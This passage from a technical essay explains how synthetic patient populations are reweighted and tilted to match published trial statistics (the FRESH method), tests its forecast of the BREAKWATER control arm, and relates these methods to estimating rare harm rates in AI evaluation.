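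A survival curve supplies several constraints of the same form as the one for a median. PRODIGE-4's curve for FOLFIRINOX shows 76% of patients alive at six months, so the first constraint requires 24% to have died by day 183. The other four require 50% to have died by day 338 (the published median), 81% by day 548, 90% by day 731 and 94% by day 913. Together, the multipliers form a step function of time, with a step at each of these dates. The function is constant after day 913, so the death rate among the remaining patients comes straight from the model. Fuller and colleagues smooth the steps slightly. In the pancreatic study, each constraint's function falls from 0.73 ten days before its date to 0.27 ten days after it.

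Other statistics are harder to use as constraints. Constraining the average square fixes the variance only if the mean is fixed too. A hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of two groups over time, cannot be used this way because it is not the average of any function of individual patients. If two populations satisfy a constraint on an average, so does any mixture of them, but two populations can share a hazard ratio that their mixture does not have. Suppose treatment halves the annual death rate from 1 to 0.5 per person in one population, and from 10 to 5 in another. In an equal mixture the hazard ratio starts at 0.5 but is 0.91 after 3.6 months, because by then most of the high-risk patients in the untreated group have died. An analyst can instead constrain the share of each group still alive at several dates.

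Some trial reports also give outcomes for subgroups. Suppose 40% of patients with liver metastases died within a year, and 64% of the weighted patients have liver metastases. The constraint function is then 1 for a patient who has liver metastases and dies within a year, and 0 otherwise. Stage 2 holds the 64% fixed, so the target is 0.40 × 0.64, or about 26%. A subgroup constraint has its own multiplier, which affects only patients in that subgroup. It can correct the modeled effect of liver metastases on survival, whereas a constraint on all patients changes everyone's odds of dying by the same factor.

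### Sampling without the model's probabilities

Using the formula for K* directly requires computing Z(λ | x) for every patient and recomputing it whenever the multipliers change. Many simulators also cannot compute the probability of the survival times they produce. Fuller and colleagues avoid both problems by using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which samples from a distribution by proposing changes and accepting only some of them.

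Each artificial patient has a current survival time y. The conditional outcome model proposes another, y′, for the same patient. Write s(y) for the sum Σ_j λ_j f_j(x, y). The Metropolis–Hastings rule multiplies the target probability of the new value by the chance of proposing the old one, and divides by the same product with the two values exchanged:

[K₀(y′ | x) exp(s(y′)) · K₀(y | x)] / [K₀(y | x) exp(s(y)) · K₀(y′ | x)] = exp(s(y′) − s(y)).

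The probabilities K₀ cancel because the model supplies both the proposals and the distribution being tilted. Z(λ | x) also cancels because it would appear in both the numerator and the denominator. The new survival time always replaces the patient's current one if the ratio is at least one, and otherwise does so with a probability equal to the ratio.

This example uses made-up multipliers for three of PRODIGE-4's dates and ignores the smoothing. The patient would currently die on day 400, and the model proposes day 700.

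| Constraint function | Multiplier | Value for day 400 | Value for day 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead by day 183 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dead by day 338 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dead by day 548 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum s(y) | | 0.9 | 0 |

The ratio is exp(0 − 0.9), or 0.41, so the computer changes the patient's survival time to 700 days with probability 0.41 and otherwise leaves it at 400. It would always accept a proposal to move from 700 days to 400. Over many proposals, the patient's survival time is below 548 days more often than under the unadjusted model, which is the purpose of the positive multiplier.

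The right multipliers are unknown at the start, so the program adjusts them as it samples, using a method that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published in 1951. After each round of proposals it computes ĝ_j, the weighted average of constraint function j over the current survival times, and makes the update

λ_j ← λ_j + γ_t (c_j − ĝ_j).

The target for deaths by day 548 is 81%. If only 76% of the weighted patients die by then, the multiplier must rise. The step size γ_t is 1/(1 + t)^0.6 at round t, or 0.063 at round 99, which would raise the multiplier by 0.063 × 0.05, or about 0.003. Fuller and colleagues cap each change at 0.001 to prevent large swings early on, so the multiplier goes from 0.900 to 0.901. The steps shrink slowly enough for a multiplier to reach any required value, and fast enough for the effect of random noise in ĝ_j to fade.

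In the pancreatic study, the sampler accepted 70% of proposed patients for MPACT and 57% for PRODIGE-4. It stopped after 31,000 rounds in both cases, with every smoothed constraint within 0.2 percentage points of its target. This efficiency depends on the model being roughly right before reweighting. The chance of accepting a proposal is at least exp(−Σ|λ_j|), which is 25% for the multipliers in the table. If their absolute values summed to 10, this lower bound would fall to about 1 in 22,000, and the sampler could spend most of its time rejecting proposals.

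The case studies did not need Metropolis–Hastings. Fuller and colleagues had tabulated each patient's survival probabilities on a time grid, so they could have computed Z(λ | x) as a sum and drawn from K* directly. They kept the algorithm because it also works with simulators that only produce samples. It also produces unweighted survival times, so an analyst only has to keep track of each patient's Stage 1 weight.

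### One projection instead of two

An analyst could also put the baseline and survival figures into a single I-projection over patients and outcomes. This joint projection usually gives a different answer, because it can match the survival figures partly by changing the mix of patients. Suppose the baseline table in the example of slow and fast tumours does not report how fast tumours grow. The joint projection then multiplies the weight of each combination of patient and outcome by 0.8 if the patient dies within a year, and by 1.2 otherwise.

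| | Share with slow-growing tumours | Risk, slow-growing | Risk, fast-growing | Overall risk | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted model | 50% | 30% | 70% | 50% | 0 |
| Two stages | 50% | 21% | 59% | 40% | 0.024 |
| Joint projection | 54% | 22% | 61% | 40% | 0.020 |

The joint projection makes a smaller total change because it explains part of the low death rate by making the trial's patients healthier. This may be right, since trials often attract people who are fitter than their records show. In that case, the two-stage method would wrongly attribute their longer survival to a difference in outcomes for patients with the same characteristics. But if the treatment was better, the joint projection distorts a population that was already correct. The overall death rate cannot show which explanation is true, and Fuller and colleagues regard neither procedure as correct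 in principle.

The two procedures agree if log Z(λ | x) is a constant plus a weighted sum of the functions constrained in the baseline table. In the example, Z is 0.885 for slow-growing tumours and 0.733 for fast-growing ones, so constraining the share of slow-growing tumours is enough to meet this condition. If the baseline table gave that share as 50%, the joint projection could not change it, and both procedures would give risks of 21% and 59%. The procedures also agree if the model's outcomes do not depend on patient characteristics. With a realistic model and a short baseline table, neither condition is likely to hold.

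Fuller and colleagues prefer two stages because the results are easier to combine. Two trials with the same entry criteria and baseline figures get the same weighted population, even if their survival curves differ. Under joint projection, each trial's survival curve would alter its population, and an analyst would have to balance the patients again to compare the treatments. For the BREAKWATER forecast, Fuller and colleagues fitted separate outcome models for three patient groups from two older trials, then applied the models to a population weighted to BREAKWATER's baseline table. An outcome model from a joint projection could also be applied to a new population, but its multipliers would come from a population that the older survival curves had already shifted.

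### When each stage recovers the truth

Matching the published figures does not guarantee the right patients or outcomes, even if the figures have no sampling error. Stage 1 recovers the trial's true baseline distribution if the correct weights are the exponential of a weighted sum of the constrained functions. With BREAKWATER's separate totals for sex and liver metastases, the weights cannot change the odds ratio between the two, so it must already be the same in the model as in the trial.

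Some averages are correct even when the weights are wrong. Suppose the true risk of dying within a year is 20%, plus 10 percentage points for men and 20 for patients with liver metastases. With 119 men and 156 patients with liver metastases among 243, the average risk is 37.7%, whichever of the 88 possible tables is the true one. The totals determine this average because sex and liver metastases contribute separately to the risk. If men with liver metastases have a further 10 points of risk, the average depends on how many such men there are, and could range from 39.1% to 42.6%.

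Entropy balancing gives the right average if either the weights have the right form or the quantity being averaged is a constant plus a weighted sum of the balanced characteristics. Qingyuan Zhao and Daniel Percival described this property in 2017 under the name double robustness. The guarantee does not extend to subgroups, and in FRESH it applies only to quantities that depend on a patient's baseline characteristics. If the model is wrong about how long a given kind of patient survives, Stage 2 has to correct it.

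Stage 2 recovers the true outcomes if Stage 1 has found the right population and the true outcome model is an exponential tilt of the original, with one set of multipliers for all patients. In the tumour example, the treatment must change the odds of death by the same factor for slow-growing and fast-growing tumours. Suppose it helps only patients with fast-growing tumours, so that the true risks are 30% and 50%. The overall risk is still 40%, so Stage 2 still gives 21% and 59%. Calibration recovery would be perfect, but both subgroup estimates would be wrong by nine percentage points. If the 50% risk for fast-growing tumours were also published, adding it as a constraint would correct both estimates.

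Matching-adjusted indirect comparison uses the recorded outcomes of real patients, so it needs no assumption about an outcome model. It still assumes that the weights balance every characteristic whose imbalance would bias the comparison. Similarly, an evaluator who has run the new model on every prompt in a pool has its real replies, but must still assume that the weighted prompts resemble the ones users will send.

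### Retraining the generator

FRESH returns a weighted sample and leaves the generative model unchanged. Another approach changes the model's parameters so that new samples meet the constraints without weights. This takes more computation at the start, but generating each sample afterwards takes no more than it did with the original model. Mandal and colleagues first reweight a sample with an exponential tilt, then use it to train a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise. Fuller and colleagues suggest that their own output could also serve as training data, though they have not tried it.

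Khalifa and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2021, estimating the multipliers from a model's own texts before retraining it. In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) developed two methods that also work for image and protein generators.

Their CGM-reward method also starts by estimating multipliers from samples of the original model. It then treats the weighted sum Σ_j λ_j h_j(x) as a reward and trains the model to increase it while staying close to the original in KL divergence. The method of Khalifa and colleagues aims at the same tilted distribution but minimises the divergence in the opposite direction. CGM-relax uses no multipliers and instead trains the model to reduce the squared distance from the targets plus a small multiple of the KL divergence, which makes the targets a soft constraint. Unlike FRESH, both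 CGM methods need a generator that can compute the probability of its own samples.

Smith and colleagues first tested the methods on artificial distributions with known solutions. One task was to halve the probability of a rare kind of sample, using batches of 100. When the rare kind made up 1% of samples, both methods removed 80–90% of the error. At 0.1%, when most batches contained no rare samples, they removed about half, and below that they did worse. A harm that occurs in 10 or 20 of every 100,000 messages is five to ten times rarer than the 0.1% case. Larger batches might help, but the generator can't learn how often to produce rare cases unless it already produces some.

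CGM-relax removed most of the error with as many as 1,000 simultaneous constraints, but CGM-reward usually failed with more than 30 because no weighting of its 100,000 samples could meet all the targets.

Three larger experiments showed how much error remained after retraining and what retraining could damage. In the protein experiment, CGM-relax used 99 constraints to make the structures produced by two protein generators more like those found in nature. The KL divergence between generated and natural proteins, measured in both directions, fell to less than a quarter of its original value for Genie2 and less than half for ESM3-open. However, both generators produced more structures that no chain of amino acids would plausibly fold into. CGM-reward could handle only 15 of the constraints and achieved smaller improvements.

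The image experiment used a generator of wild-animal faces that produced lions 36% of the time and foxes or wolves less than 7% of the time. The goal was equal shares of six animals. CGM-relax cut the total variation distance from equal shares (half the sum of the absolute differences) from 0.306 to 0.101, while CGM-reward barely changed the shares. But about 8% of CGM-relax's new images showed none of the six animals, and some blended several. Retraining a generator can introduce new kinds of error like these. Weighting the original images could have equalised the shares without creating any hybrids.

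Smith and colleagues used the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT to write children's stories about people in various professions. Initially, only 18% of its stories about a lawyer made the lawyer a woman. They trained it to write about men and women equally often in each of eight professions. CGM-relax reduced the imbalance by up to 94%, compared with roughly 81% for Khalifa and colleagues' method, but CGM-relax moved the model further from its original distribution. CGM-reward did slightly better than the older method at the same distance. Example stories showed no loss of quality.

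An evaluator could use such training on a model that writes simulated user messages, but not on the model under test, because it would change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Even then, the effect on anything outside the constraints would be uncertain. Smith and colleagues checked six professions they had left out of the training, and found that the balance between men and women improved significantly in four and got worse in two.

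## How reconstructions of clinical trials are tested

Calibration recovery, which compares a reconstructed trial with the published figures it was fitted to, is the easiest and weakest check. Fuller and colleagues fitted artificial pancreatic cancer patients to MPACT and PRODIGE-4, then compared the survival curves with the published ones. At every fitted point, the artificial curve reached the published share within six days of the published date. They also fitted artificial colorectal cancer patients to three groups from older trials, and all six reconstructed medians came within 0.1 months of the published values. A large gap would have indicated a programming error or a solver that stopped too early, but a small gap is no evidence that the reconstruction is accurate for figures it wasn't fitted to.

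### Comparing two pancreatic cancer treatments

Median survival was about 79 days longer in PRODIGE-4's FOLFIRINOX arm than in MPACT's gemcitabine and nab-paclitaxel arm, and 79.6 days longer in the reconstructions. Fuller and colleagues reweighted the artificial MPACT patients to match PRODIGE-4's baseline table, which raised the patients' median survival from 257.1 to 284.3 days. By this estimate, differences between the patients account for 27.2 days of the gap between the reconstructions, and the other 52.4 days are the advantage of FOLFIRINOX.

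To measure the uncertainty, they rebuilt individual survival times from each published curve with the algorithm of Guyot and colleagues. They drew 100 random resamples of these times for each trial, refitted the outcomes to each resample, and compared all 10,000 pairs of resamples across the two trials. The hazard ratio was 0.867, meaning that patients on FOLFIRINOX died at a rate about 13% lower. Its 95% interval, 0.709 to 1.077, included 1, which would mean no difference. Over two years, FOLFIRINOX added 34 days of life on average, with an interval from 11 days lost to 80 days gained. Analysing the artificial patients without resampling would have given a much narrower interval that excluded 1, because it would have treated the published curves as exact.

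The 27.2-day figure is less certain than it looks, because it comes from a single run and has no interval. Across the resamples, the reweighted MPACT patients had a median of 269 days, with an interval from 248 to 309. With the same starting point of 257 days, differences between the patients would then account for only about 12 days.

No trial has randomly assigned patients like PRODIGE-4's to these two treatments at full dose. Two similar randomised trials were reported in 2025, GENERATE in Japan (527 patients) and PASS-01 in North America (160 patients). In both, median survival was longer on gemcitabine and nab-paclitaxel, the opposite of the FRESH estimate. But both used a modified FOLFIRINOX. GENERATE, for example, reduced the dose of irinotecan, one of the drugs in FOLFIRINOX, from 180 to 150 mg per square metre of body surface. GENERATE also admitted patients with recurrent cancer,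 and PASS-01 excluded carriers of certain inherited mutations. PASS-01 enrolled its patients between 2020 and 2024, at least eight years after enrolment in PRODIGE-4 and MPACT had ended. Any of these differences could reverse a modest advantage, so the two trials do not refute the estimate, but they do not support it either.

One study of patient records did find, like FRESH, that patients lived longer on FOLFIRINOX. Among patients in Alberta, Devon Boyne and colleagues (2023) found a median survival of 8.3 months on FOLFIRINOX and 5.1 months on the alternative. However, both estimates adjust only for recorded differences between patients. If PRODIGE-4's patients had lower levels of the tumour marker CA19-9, or better supportive care, the FRESH estimate would wrongly include the resulting benefit in the effect of FOLFIRINOX.

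### Forecasting the BREAKWATER control arm

Fuller and colleagues forecast the survival of the 243 patients in the BREAKWATER control arm from the trial's entry criteria and baseline table, without using any of its outcomes. The forecast can therefore be scored against the patients' actual survival.

The outcomes came from two older trials. NO16966 enrolled 2,034 patients between 2003 and 2005 and compared two chemotherapy combinations, CAPOX and FOLFOX, each given to 1,017 patients. In TRIBE, an Italian trial that enrolled patients from 2008 to 2011, 252 patients received a third combination, FOLFOXIRI, together with the drug bevacizumab. These treatments account for 91% of the BREAKWATER control arm. But both older trials admitted patients whatever their BRAF status. NO16966 did not report BRAF status, and TRIBE had only 16 BRAF-mutant patients on FOLFOXIRI, too few to fit a curve to. The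 published curves therefore determine survival for colorectal cancer patients in general, and the generative model alone determines how much worse patients with the BRAF V600E mutation do.

Fuller and colleagues started with artificial patients of every genetic type, sorted into three groups by chemotherapy. They applied both stages of FRESH to each group to match its source trial's baseline table and published curves for overall survival and progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies). They then pooled the groups, removed everyone who failed BREAKWATER's entry criteria, including everyone without the mutation, and weighted the remaining patients to match BREAKWATER's baseline table. Based on the trial's mix of treatments, the FOLFOX group received 52% of the total weight, the FOLFOXIRI group 27% and the CAPOX group 21%.

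They split the outcome model's training data into five parts and trained five versions of the model, each without one of the parts. They then repeated this calculation 500 times, running each version with 100 resamples of the older trials' survival curves. The forecast is the average of the 500 results, and its interval covers the middle 95% of them. They compared the forecast with an updated BREAKWATER analysis, whose figures differ slightly from those of Kopetz and colleagues because it includes data up to January 2025.

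| BREAKWATER control arm | Published (95% interval) | Forecast (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Median overall survival, months | 15.1 (13.7–17.7) | 14.49 (13.00–15.65) |
| Alive at 6 months | 87.4% (82.8–91.3) | 86.6% (81.8–90.1) |
| Alive at 12 months | 66.0% (59.5–71.8) | 60.1% (55.6–64.2) |
| Alive at 18 months | 42.2% (35.0–48.7) | 37.3% (32.6–40.9) |
| Alive at 24 months | 29.0% (22.1–36.3) | 22.4% (18.0–26.2) |
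| Alive at 30 months | 19.6% (12.8–27.3) | 12.9% (10.0–16.3) |
| Median progression-free survival, months | 7.1 (6.8–8.5) | 7.72 (7.26–8.15) |
| Progression-free at 6 months | 61.0% (53.7–67.6) | 64.0% (60.7–67.0) |
| Progression-free at 12 months | 29.2% (21.8–36.5) | 21.7% (18.3–24.8) |
| Progression-free at 18 months | 19.1% (12.7–26.6) | 8.5% (6.3–10.8) |
| Progression-free at 24 months | 13.9% (6.9–23.4) | 5.2% (3.9–7.0) |

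Both forecast medians came within about 0.6 months of the published values. The forecast fell inside the trial's interval for 8 of the 11 statistics, including all 6 for overall survival. But the published value fell inside the forecast's interval for only 3.

The two scores differ because the trial's interval and the forecast's interval cover different sources of error. The trial's interval is wide because 243 patients are a small sample. The forecast's interval covers uncertainty about the model and the older curves, but not chance variation among the BREAKWATER patients. A fair test would allow for both errors, and in a rough calculation that combines them, only the progression-free shares at 18 and 24 months are off by two standard errors or more.

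That is a respectable result for a forecast of this kind, though the score of 8 out of 11 makes it look better than it is. The trial's intervals are so wide that a forecast can be far off and still count as a success, as the one for survival at 30 months did despite being a third too low. The 11 statistics are also points on only two curves, so they are not 11 separate tests. The errors also have a pattern, since the forecasts for all seven shares at 12 months or later were too low.

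A much simpler forecast would reuse the medians from earlier studies of BRAF-mutant patients, which BREAKWATER's protocol gives as about 12 months for overall survival and about 7 months for progression-free survival. The largest of those studies pooled 250 patients from four trials and found a median overall survival of 11.4 months. The protocol's figure for overall survival is about 3 months too low, a much larger error than FRESH's. But its figure for progression-free survival is almost exactly right, while FRESH's is 0.6 months too high. FRESH also gave complete survival curves, which the literature summary did not, but the later parts of those curves were the least accurate.

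### Why the later survival figures were too low

The largest relative error was in progression-free survival at 24 months, where the forecast was 5.2% and the published figure was 13.9%. One cause is that the last progression-free targets from NO16966 were at about 17 and 18 months, and the two groups fitted to that trial carried 73% of the forecast's weight. The tilt leaves the model's rates unchanged after the last target, so most of the 24-month forecast was the model's own estimate for BRAF-mutant patients.

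The definition of progression also differed. In the older trials, the doctors running the study judged whether a cancer had grown. BREAKWATER's main figures come from central reviewers who did not know which treatment a patient had received. These reviewers judged 19.1% of patients to be progression-free at 18 months, while BREAKWATER's own investigators judged 11.6% to be. Comparing the forecast with the investigators' figures instead reduces its error from 10.6 percentage points to 3.1 at 18 months and from 7.5 to 4.6 at 12 months, but increases it from 3.0 to 6.5 at six months. An AI evaluator could have the same problem if a company's classifier and the evaluator's own labels are based on different definitions of a distressed user.

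The trial results used to check the reconstruction are uncertain at later follow-up times, because only 11 patients were still under observation without progression at 18 months, and only 3 at 24 months. The overall survival figures may also change, because they come from an interim analysis with 148 deaths in the control arm.

Later treatment probably explains part of the error in overall survival. Of the 139 control patients who received another drug treatment after the trial's chemotherapy, 100 got one that included a BRAF inhibitor. Such treatment did not exist when patients in NO16966 and TRIBE fell ill again, so their survival curves could not reflect it. Fuller and colleagues note that the model may still have underestimated the danger of the BRAF mutation, an error in the opposite direction that would have made the forecast too high. The two errors could partly cancel, and one cannot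 tell from the match between 14.49 and 15.1 months whether they did.

### Correcting the BRAF subgroup

The model had at first badly underestimated the danger of the BRAF V600E mutation. Developers save copies of a neural network at intervals during training and normally keep the one with the lowest average error on held-out patients. The copies chosen this way predicted that median survival with the mutation would be 0.88 times the median without it, but the observed ratio in the same held-out patients was 0.45. If median survival without the mutation were 25 months, a ratio of 0.88 would put the median with it at 22 months, and a ratio of 0.45 at about 11.

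Fuller and colleagues corrected this in two steps. First, they chose the saved copy that best predicted the survival gap between patients with and without the mutation, considering only copies whose average error was within 5% of the lowest. This brought the ratio down to 0.64. They then continued training on 2,355 patients with previously untreated metastatic colorectal cancer, 164 of whom had the mutation. They stopped when the predicted ratios were closest to the observed ones, while limiting how much overall accuracy could fall. The final ratio was 0.56 among patients who met TRIBE's entry criteria and 0.59 among those who met NO16966's. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy slightly, because they used the same held-out patients to choose the stopping point and to measure the result.

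The model's low average error had hidden the problem because only about one in ten patients with metastatic colorectal cancer has the mutation. Even after the correction, the five versions of the model gave median survival forecasts from 13.28 to 15.19 months, and differences between versions accounted for 76% of the variation among the 500 forecasts. More precise survival curves from the older trials would therefore have helped much less than data on more BRAF-mutant patients. The one available check against such patients in the source trials was too weak to help. The forecast median for the FOLFOXIRI group, 16.8 months, fell within the interval for TRIBE's 16 BRAF-mutant patients, but that interval runs from 8.2 to 28.6 months.

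BREAKWATER's results were already public when Fuller and colleagues built the forecast, which they call retrospective. They state that they used no BREAKWATER data in the correction or any other fit to outcomes, but they could have known the results when they chose the source trials and the rules for correcting the model. People who know the results tend, even unintentionally, to look for the cause of a bad forecast but accept one that is right by luck. Posting a forecast before a trial reports its results would remove this doubt.

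One trial would also not be enough to establish how far such forecasts can be trusted. Yang (2026) points out in *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* that a model can predict past patients' outcomes well and still be biased for a new trial, because standard care, the patients or the measurement of outcomes may have changed. If the new trial has no control group, researchers cannot detect the bias from its data.

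### Hiding the treatment from the simulator

The BREAKWATER forecast concerned patients on standard chemotherapy, so it did not test whether the model can predict a new drug's effects. A simulator could forecast many trials well based only on how patients with a given disease usually fare. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) introduces a test for this, which compares a simulator's predictions with those of an otherwise identical one whose input omits the treatment being tested.

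Koyun collected 9,996 comparisons between a treatment group and a control group from 7,207 trials in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The simulators had to predict the difference between the groups on the trial's main outcome. One simulator learned from trials with results posted before 2023. Three language models instead read the description of each trial. The main test used 878 comparisons posted in 2023 or later, all with yes-or-no outcomes. The blind versions saw the disease, the entry criteria, the outcome and the type of control group, but not the name or description of the treatment. The score, called interventional skill, is

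1 − (mean squared error with the treatment shown) / (mean squared error with it hidden).

It is zero if knowing the treatment makes no difference and negative if it makes the predictions worse. The middle columns below give the share of error each simulator removed, compared with always predicting the average difference from the earlier trials.

| Simulator | Error removed, treatment hidden | Error removed, treatment shown | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
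|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the registry | 30% | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |

All four simulators beat the simple average when shown the treatment, but this does not establish that all four can predict treatment effects, because the registry-trained simulator did better without the treatment. Koyun tried other ways of giving this simulator the treatment text, and none produced a clearly positive score. Sampling noise in the trials does not explain this, since it would still allow a score of up to 0.87.

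Claude Sonnet 5's predictions depended partly on the treatment. When Koyun swapped the descriptions of the two groups, Claude's prediction changed sign in 86% of the cases where it had predicted a real difference, compared with 7% for the registry-trained simulator. Naming an unrelated drug made Claude's predictions worse than naming none. But Claude was overconfident, since its 90% intervals contained the true result only 70% of the time.

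Two problems make the scores harder to interpret. First, the language models may have read some of the trial results during training. Koyun identified 217 comparisons that were too recent for Llama to have seen, since its training data end in December 2023. Llama scored 0.01 on these, but the interval from −0.10 to 0.12 is too wide to show whether earlier exposure affected its scores. Second, the blind versions still contained clues to the hidden drug. Claude Haiku 4.5 guessed the drug's class correctly from the remaining text 45% of the time, against 2% by chance, so the scores understate how much the treatment matters to the predictions.

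Koyun did not test the model behind FRESH, but the same control would be appropriate for it too. It would be most useful for the pancreatic comparison, which attributes 52 days of survival to a difference between drugs. The control also applies to AI evaluation, with the new model in place of the new drug. If harm rates barely change from one release to the next, a forecast can be accurate without using any information about the new model. Hiding which model is being tested would show whether the forecast depends on the model's identity.

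### False positives from synthetic patients

Researchers often want synthetic patients to fill out a small control group, but a statistical test may then count them as real. Chassat, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Valid Generative Clinical Trial Data with Survival Endpoints*, measured the consequences in 100 simulated trials, each with 300 treated patients and 300 controls. They trained generators on 100, 200 or all 300 of the controls, produced 200 synthetic control groups of 300 from each generator, and compared every group with the treated patients using a standard survival test. When the treatment does nothing, the test should report an effect 5% of the time. This type I error rate was above 5% with all four generators, including two new ones that scored well on resemblance to the real data. The tests' power to detect real effects was often wrong too.

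Even an excellent generator would have this problem. Suppose the treatment has no effect and the generator perfectly reproduces the survival pattern of its 300 training patients. Chance can still make the synthetic and treated groups differ, through the choice of treated patients, the choice of training patients and the synthetic draw. The test accounts for chance in only two groups of 300, so it omits one of these sources. The variance of the difference is then 1.5 times what the test assumes, and the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 11%. With only 100 training patients, the variance is 2.5 times what the test assumes and the rate is about 22%.

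As a partial remedy, Chassat and colleagues kept the one of the 200 synthetic groups whose survival differed least from that of the real controls. This removes much of the random variation from drawing a synthetic group, but not the variation from training on a small set of patients. With this selection, the new generators came close to the expected power for a full control group when patients dropped out of the simulated trials independently of their characteristics. False positives were still somewhat too common when the synthetic group was larger than the real one it came from. When dropout depended on patients' characteristics, the gain in power was smaller or absent.

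A study of real trials reached a more favourable conclusion. El Kababji, Mitsakakis and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Insufficiently Accruing Oncology Clinical Trials Using Generative Models*, took nine completed breast cancer trials and removed the last 10% to 50% of the patients to join. They trained generators on the remaining patients, replaced the missing ones with synthetic patients, and repeated the published analyses. They measured success in four ways:

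- whether the new estimate fell inside the original 95% interval;
- whether it had the same direction and statistical significance as the original;
- whether the two estimates differed by more than chance would explain;
- how far their intervals overlapped.

The best generator built each patient one characteristic at a time with decision trees. When it replaced up to 40% of patients, its estimates always fell inside the original intervals and never differed significantly from the original estimates. The intervals overlapped by 80% to 92% on average, and the direction and significance matched in 88% to 100% of the analyses. These figures leave out the smallest trial, which had too few patients for the generator to work. Copying randomly chosen remaining patients did nearly as well, matching the direction and significance in 78% to 89% of the analyses.

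Much of this success comes from the choice of trials. Most of the original analyses had found no significant effect, and that conclusion is easy to reproduce. El Kababji and colleagues also analysed the reduced trials without adding synthetic patients. The direction and significance of the effect still matched the original in 8 of 9 analyses with 20% of patients missing, and in 7 of 9 with half missing, so synthetic patients could add little. The researchers also found no sign that treatment effects had changed during recruitment, so the missing patients resembled the ones the generator had learned from. This helps explain the good results, because reconstructing such patients is much easier than forecasting a trial with a new kind of patient.

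A trial of the drug olanzapine found a statistically significant result, but the result was no longer significant when half of the patients were missing. With synthetic patients from the best generator added, it stayed significant with up to 40% missing. This agreed with the full trial, but the synthetic patients contain no new observations of the drug, and the same procedure could make a chance difference among the early patients look significant. Nine trials with unknown true effects cannot show how often that would happen, so simulations with known true effects are needed.

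Yang describes a safer use for such models. Researchers run an ordinary randomised trial, and a model trained on earlier patients predicts each participant's outcome from baseline characteristics. The analysis then adjusts for that prediction. If the correlation between predicted and real outcomes is ρ, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimated treatment effect by 1 − ρ². A poor model makes the trial less efficient but does not bias it, because the trial still compares real patients who were randomly assigned. In the AWARE trial in Alzheimer's disease, this kind of adjustment reduced the unexplained variance by 9% to 15%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4.

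### Rare adverse events

All of these tests used common outcomes, such as death, cancer progression or a trial's main endpoint. The closest work on side effects that Koyun mentions is by Qixuan Hu and colleagues (2026), who predict which group in a trial will have more serious adverse events, but not the rate of those events.

The rarest outcome in the BREAKWATER forecast had a published frequency of 13.9%. The harm in the earlier example of adversarial prompts was roughly a thousand times rarer, occurring in about 14 of every 100,000 messages. A trial the size of BREAKWATER's control arm would be too small to test a forecast for such an event. If none of 243 patients has a particular side effect, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is 1.2%, so forecasts of one case in 100 patients and one in 100,000 would both be consistent with the result. To expect ten cases of an event that affects 14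 people in 100,000, researchers would have to follow about 70,000 patients.

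## Why matched totals leave a rare rate undetermined

Matching published totals does not guarantee the right harm rate, and an evaluator with no record of real use has nothing to test the forecast against. In the example with ordinary, coding and distress prompts, the report gave every type's share, and the estimate of 13.0 failures per 100,000 followed by arithmetic. But that arithmetic assumed that the distress messages people really send are, on average, as risky as the ones in the pool.

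Suppose a tenth of the pool's distress prompts are severe, and the model fails on 10% of those and never fails on the rest, which are mild. The average failure rate for distress prompts is still 1%, so the earlier calculation does not change. But the usage report gives only the total share of distress messages, 0.2%, not how many are severe. Ordinary and coding messages contribute 11.0 failures per 100,000 either way, while distress messages can contribute anything from 0, if all are mild, to 20, if all are severe.

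| Mild distress, share of use | Severe distress, share of use | Failures per 100,000 | KL divergence from the pool (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20% | 0% | 11.0 | 0.3796 |
| 0.18% | 0.02% | 13.0 | 0.3794 |
| 0.14% | 0.06% | 17.0 | 0.3797 |
| 0% | 0.20% | 31.0 | 0.3840 |

All four rows match the published shares exactly. Minimum KL selects the row with 13.0 failures because that row keeps the pool's ratio of nine mild prompts to one severe prompt. Whoever assembled the pool set that ratio, perhaps without thinking about it, and the ratio in real users' prompts may be very different.

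### When the totals do fix a rate

Write T for the true distribution of real use, Q* for the I-projection and g(x) for the probability that the model fails on prompt x. Both distributions satisfy the constraints, so they give every constrained function h_j the same average. We can therefore subtract any constant a and any weighted sum of the h_j from g without changing the error in the estimated rate:

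E_T[g] − E_Q*[g] = E_Q*[(T/Q* − 1)(g − a − Σ_j b_j h_j)].

The first bracket measures how wrong the weights are, and the second contains the part of the harm function that the published statistics do not capture. The error is zero if either bracket is zero everywhere. The second can be zero if g is a constant plus a weighted sum of the constrained functions, as it would be if the model failed equally often on all prompts of the same type. The first is zero if the logarithm of T/P, the ratio of the true distribution to the reference, has that form. These two conditions are why entropy balancing is doubly robust. If neither holds, the estimate is right only when the two brackets happen to be uncorrelated.

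In the row with 17.0 failures, severe prompts are three times as common as in the projection. The model also fails on them nine percentage points more often than on the average distress prompt. Both brackets are therefore large for severe prompts, which account for most of the error of 4 failures per 100,000, and mild prompts add a small amount. Errors of this kind are likely in practice because general usage reports often leave out the features that make a prompt dangerous.

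### Computing the range

With four kinds of prompt, the range from 11.0 to 31.0 is easy to find by hand. In a larger problem an evaluator can find it by linear programming, a standard technique for maximising or minimising a weighted sum under linear conditions. The unknowns are the shares q(x) of each kind of case in real use. The upper bound is the solution to

maximise Σₓ q(x) g(x) subject to Σₓ q(x) h_j(x) = c_j for every j, Σₓ q(x) = 1 and q(x) ≥ 0.

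Minimising the same sum gives the lower bound. The I-projection satisfies the same constraints, so its estimate always lies within the range. *Partial identification via conditional linear programs* (2025) sets out bounds of this form and their duals. Each bound is sharp, meaning that some distribution satisfying the constraints attains it.

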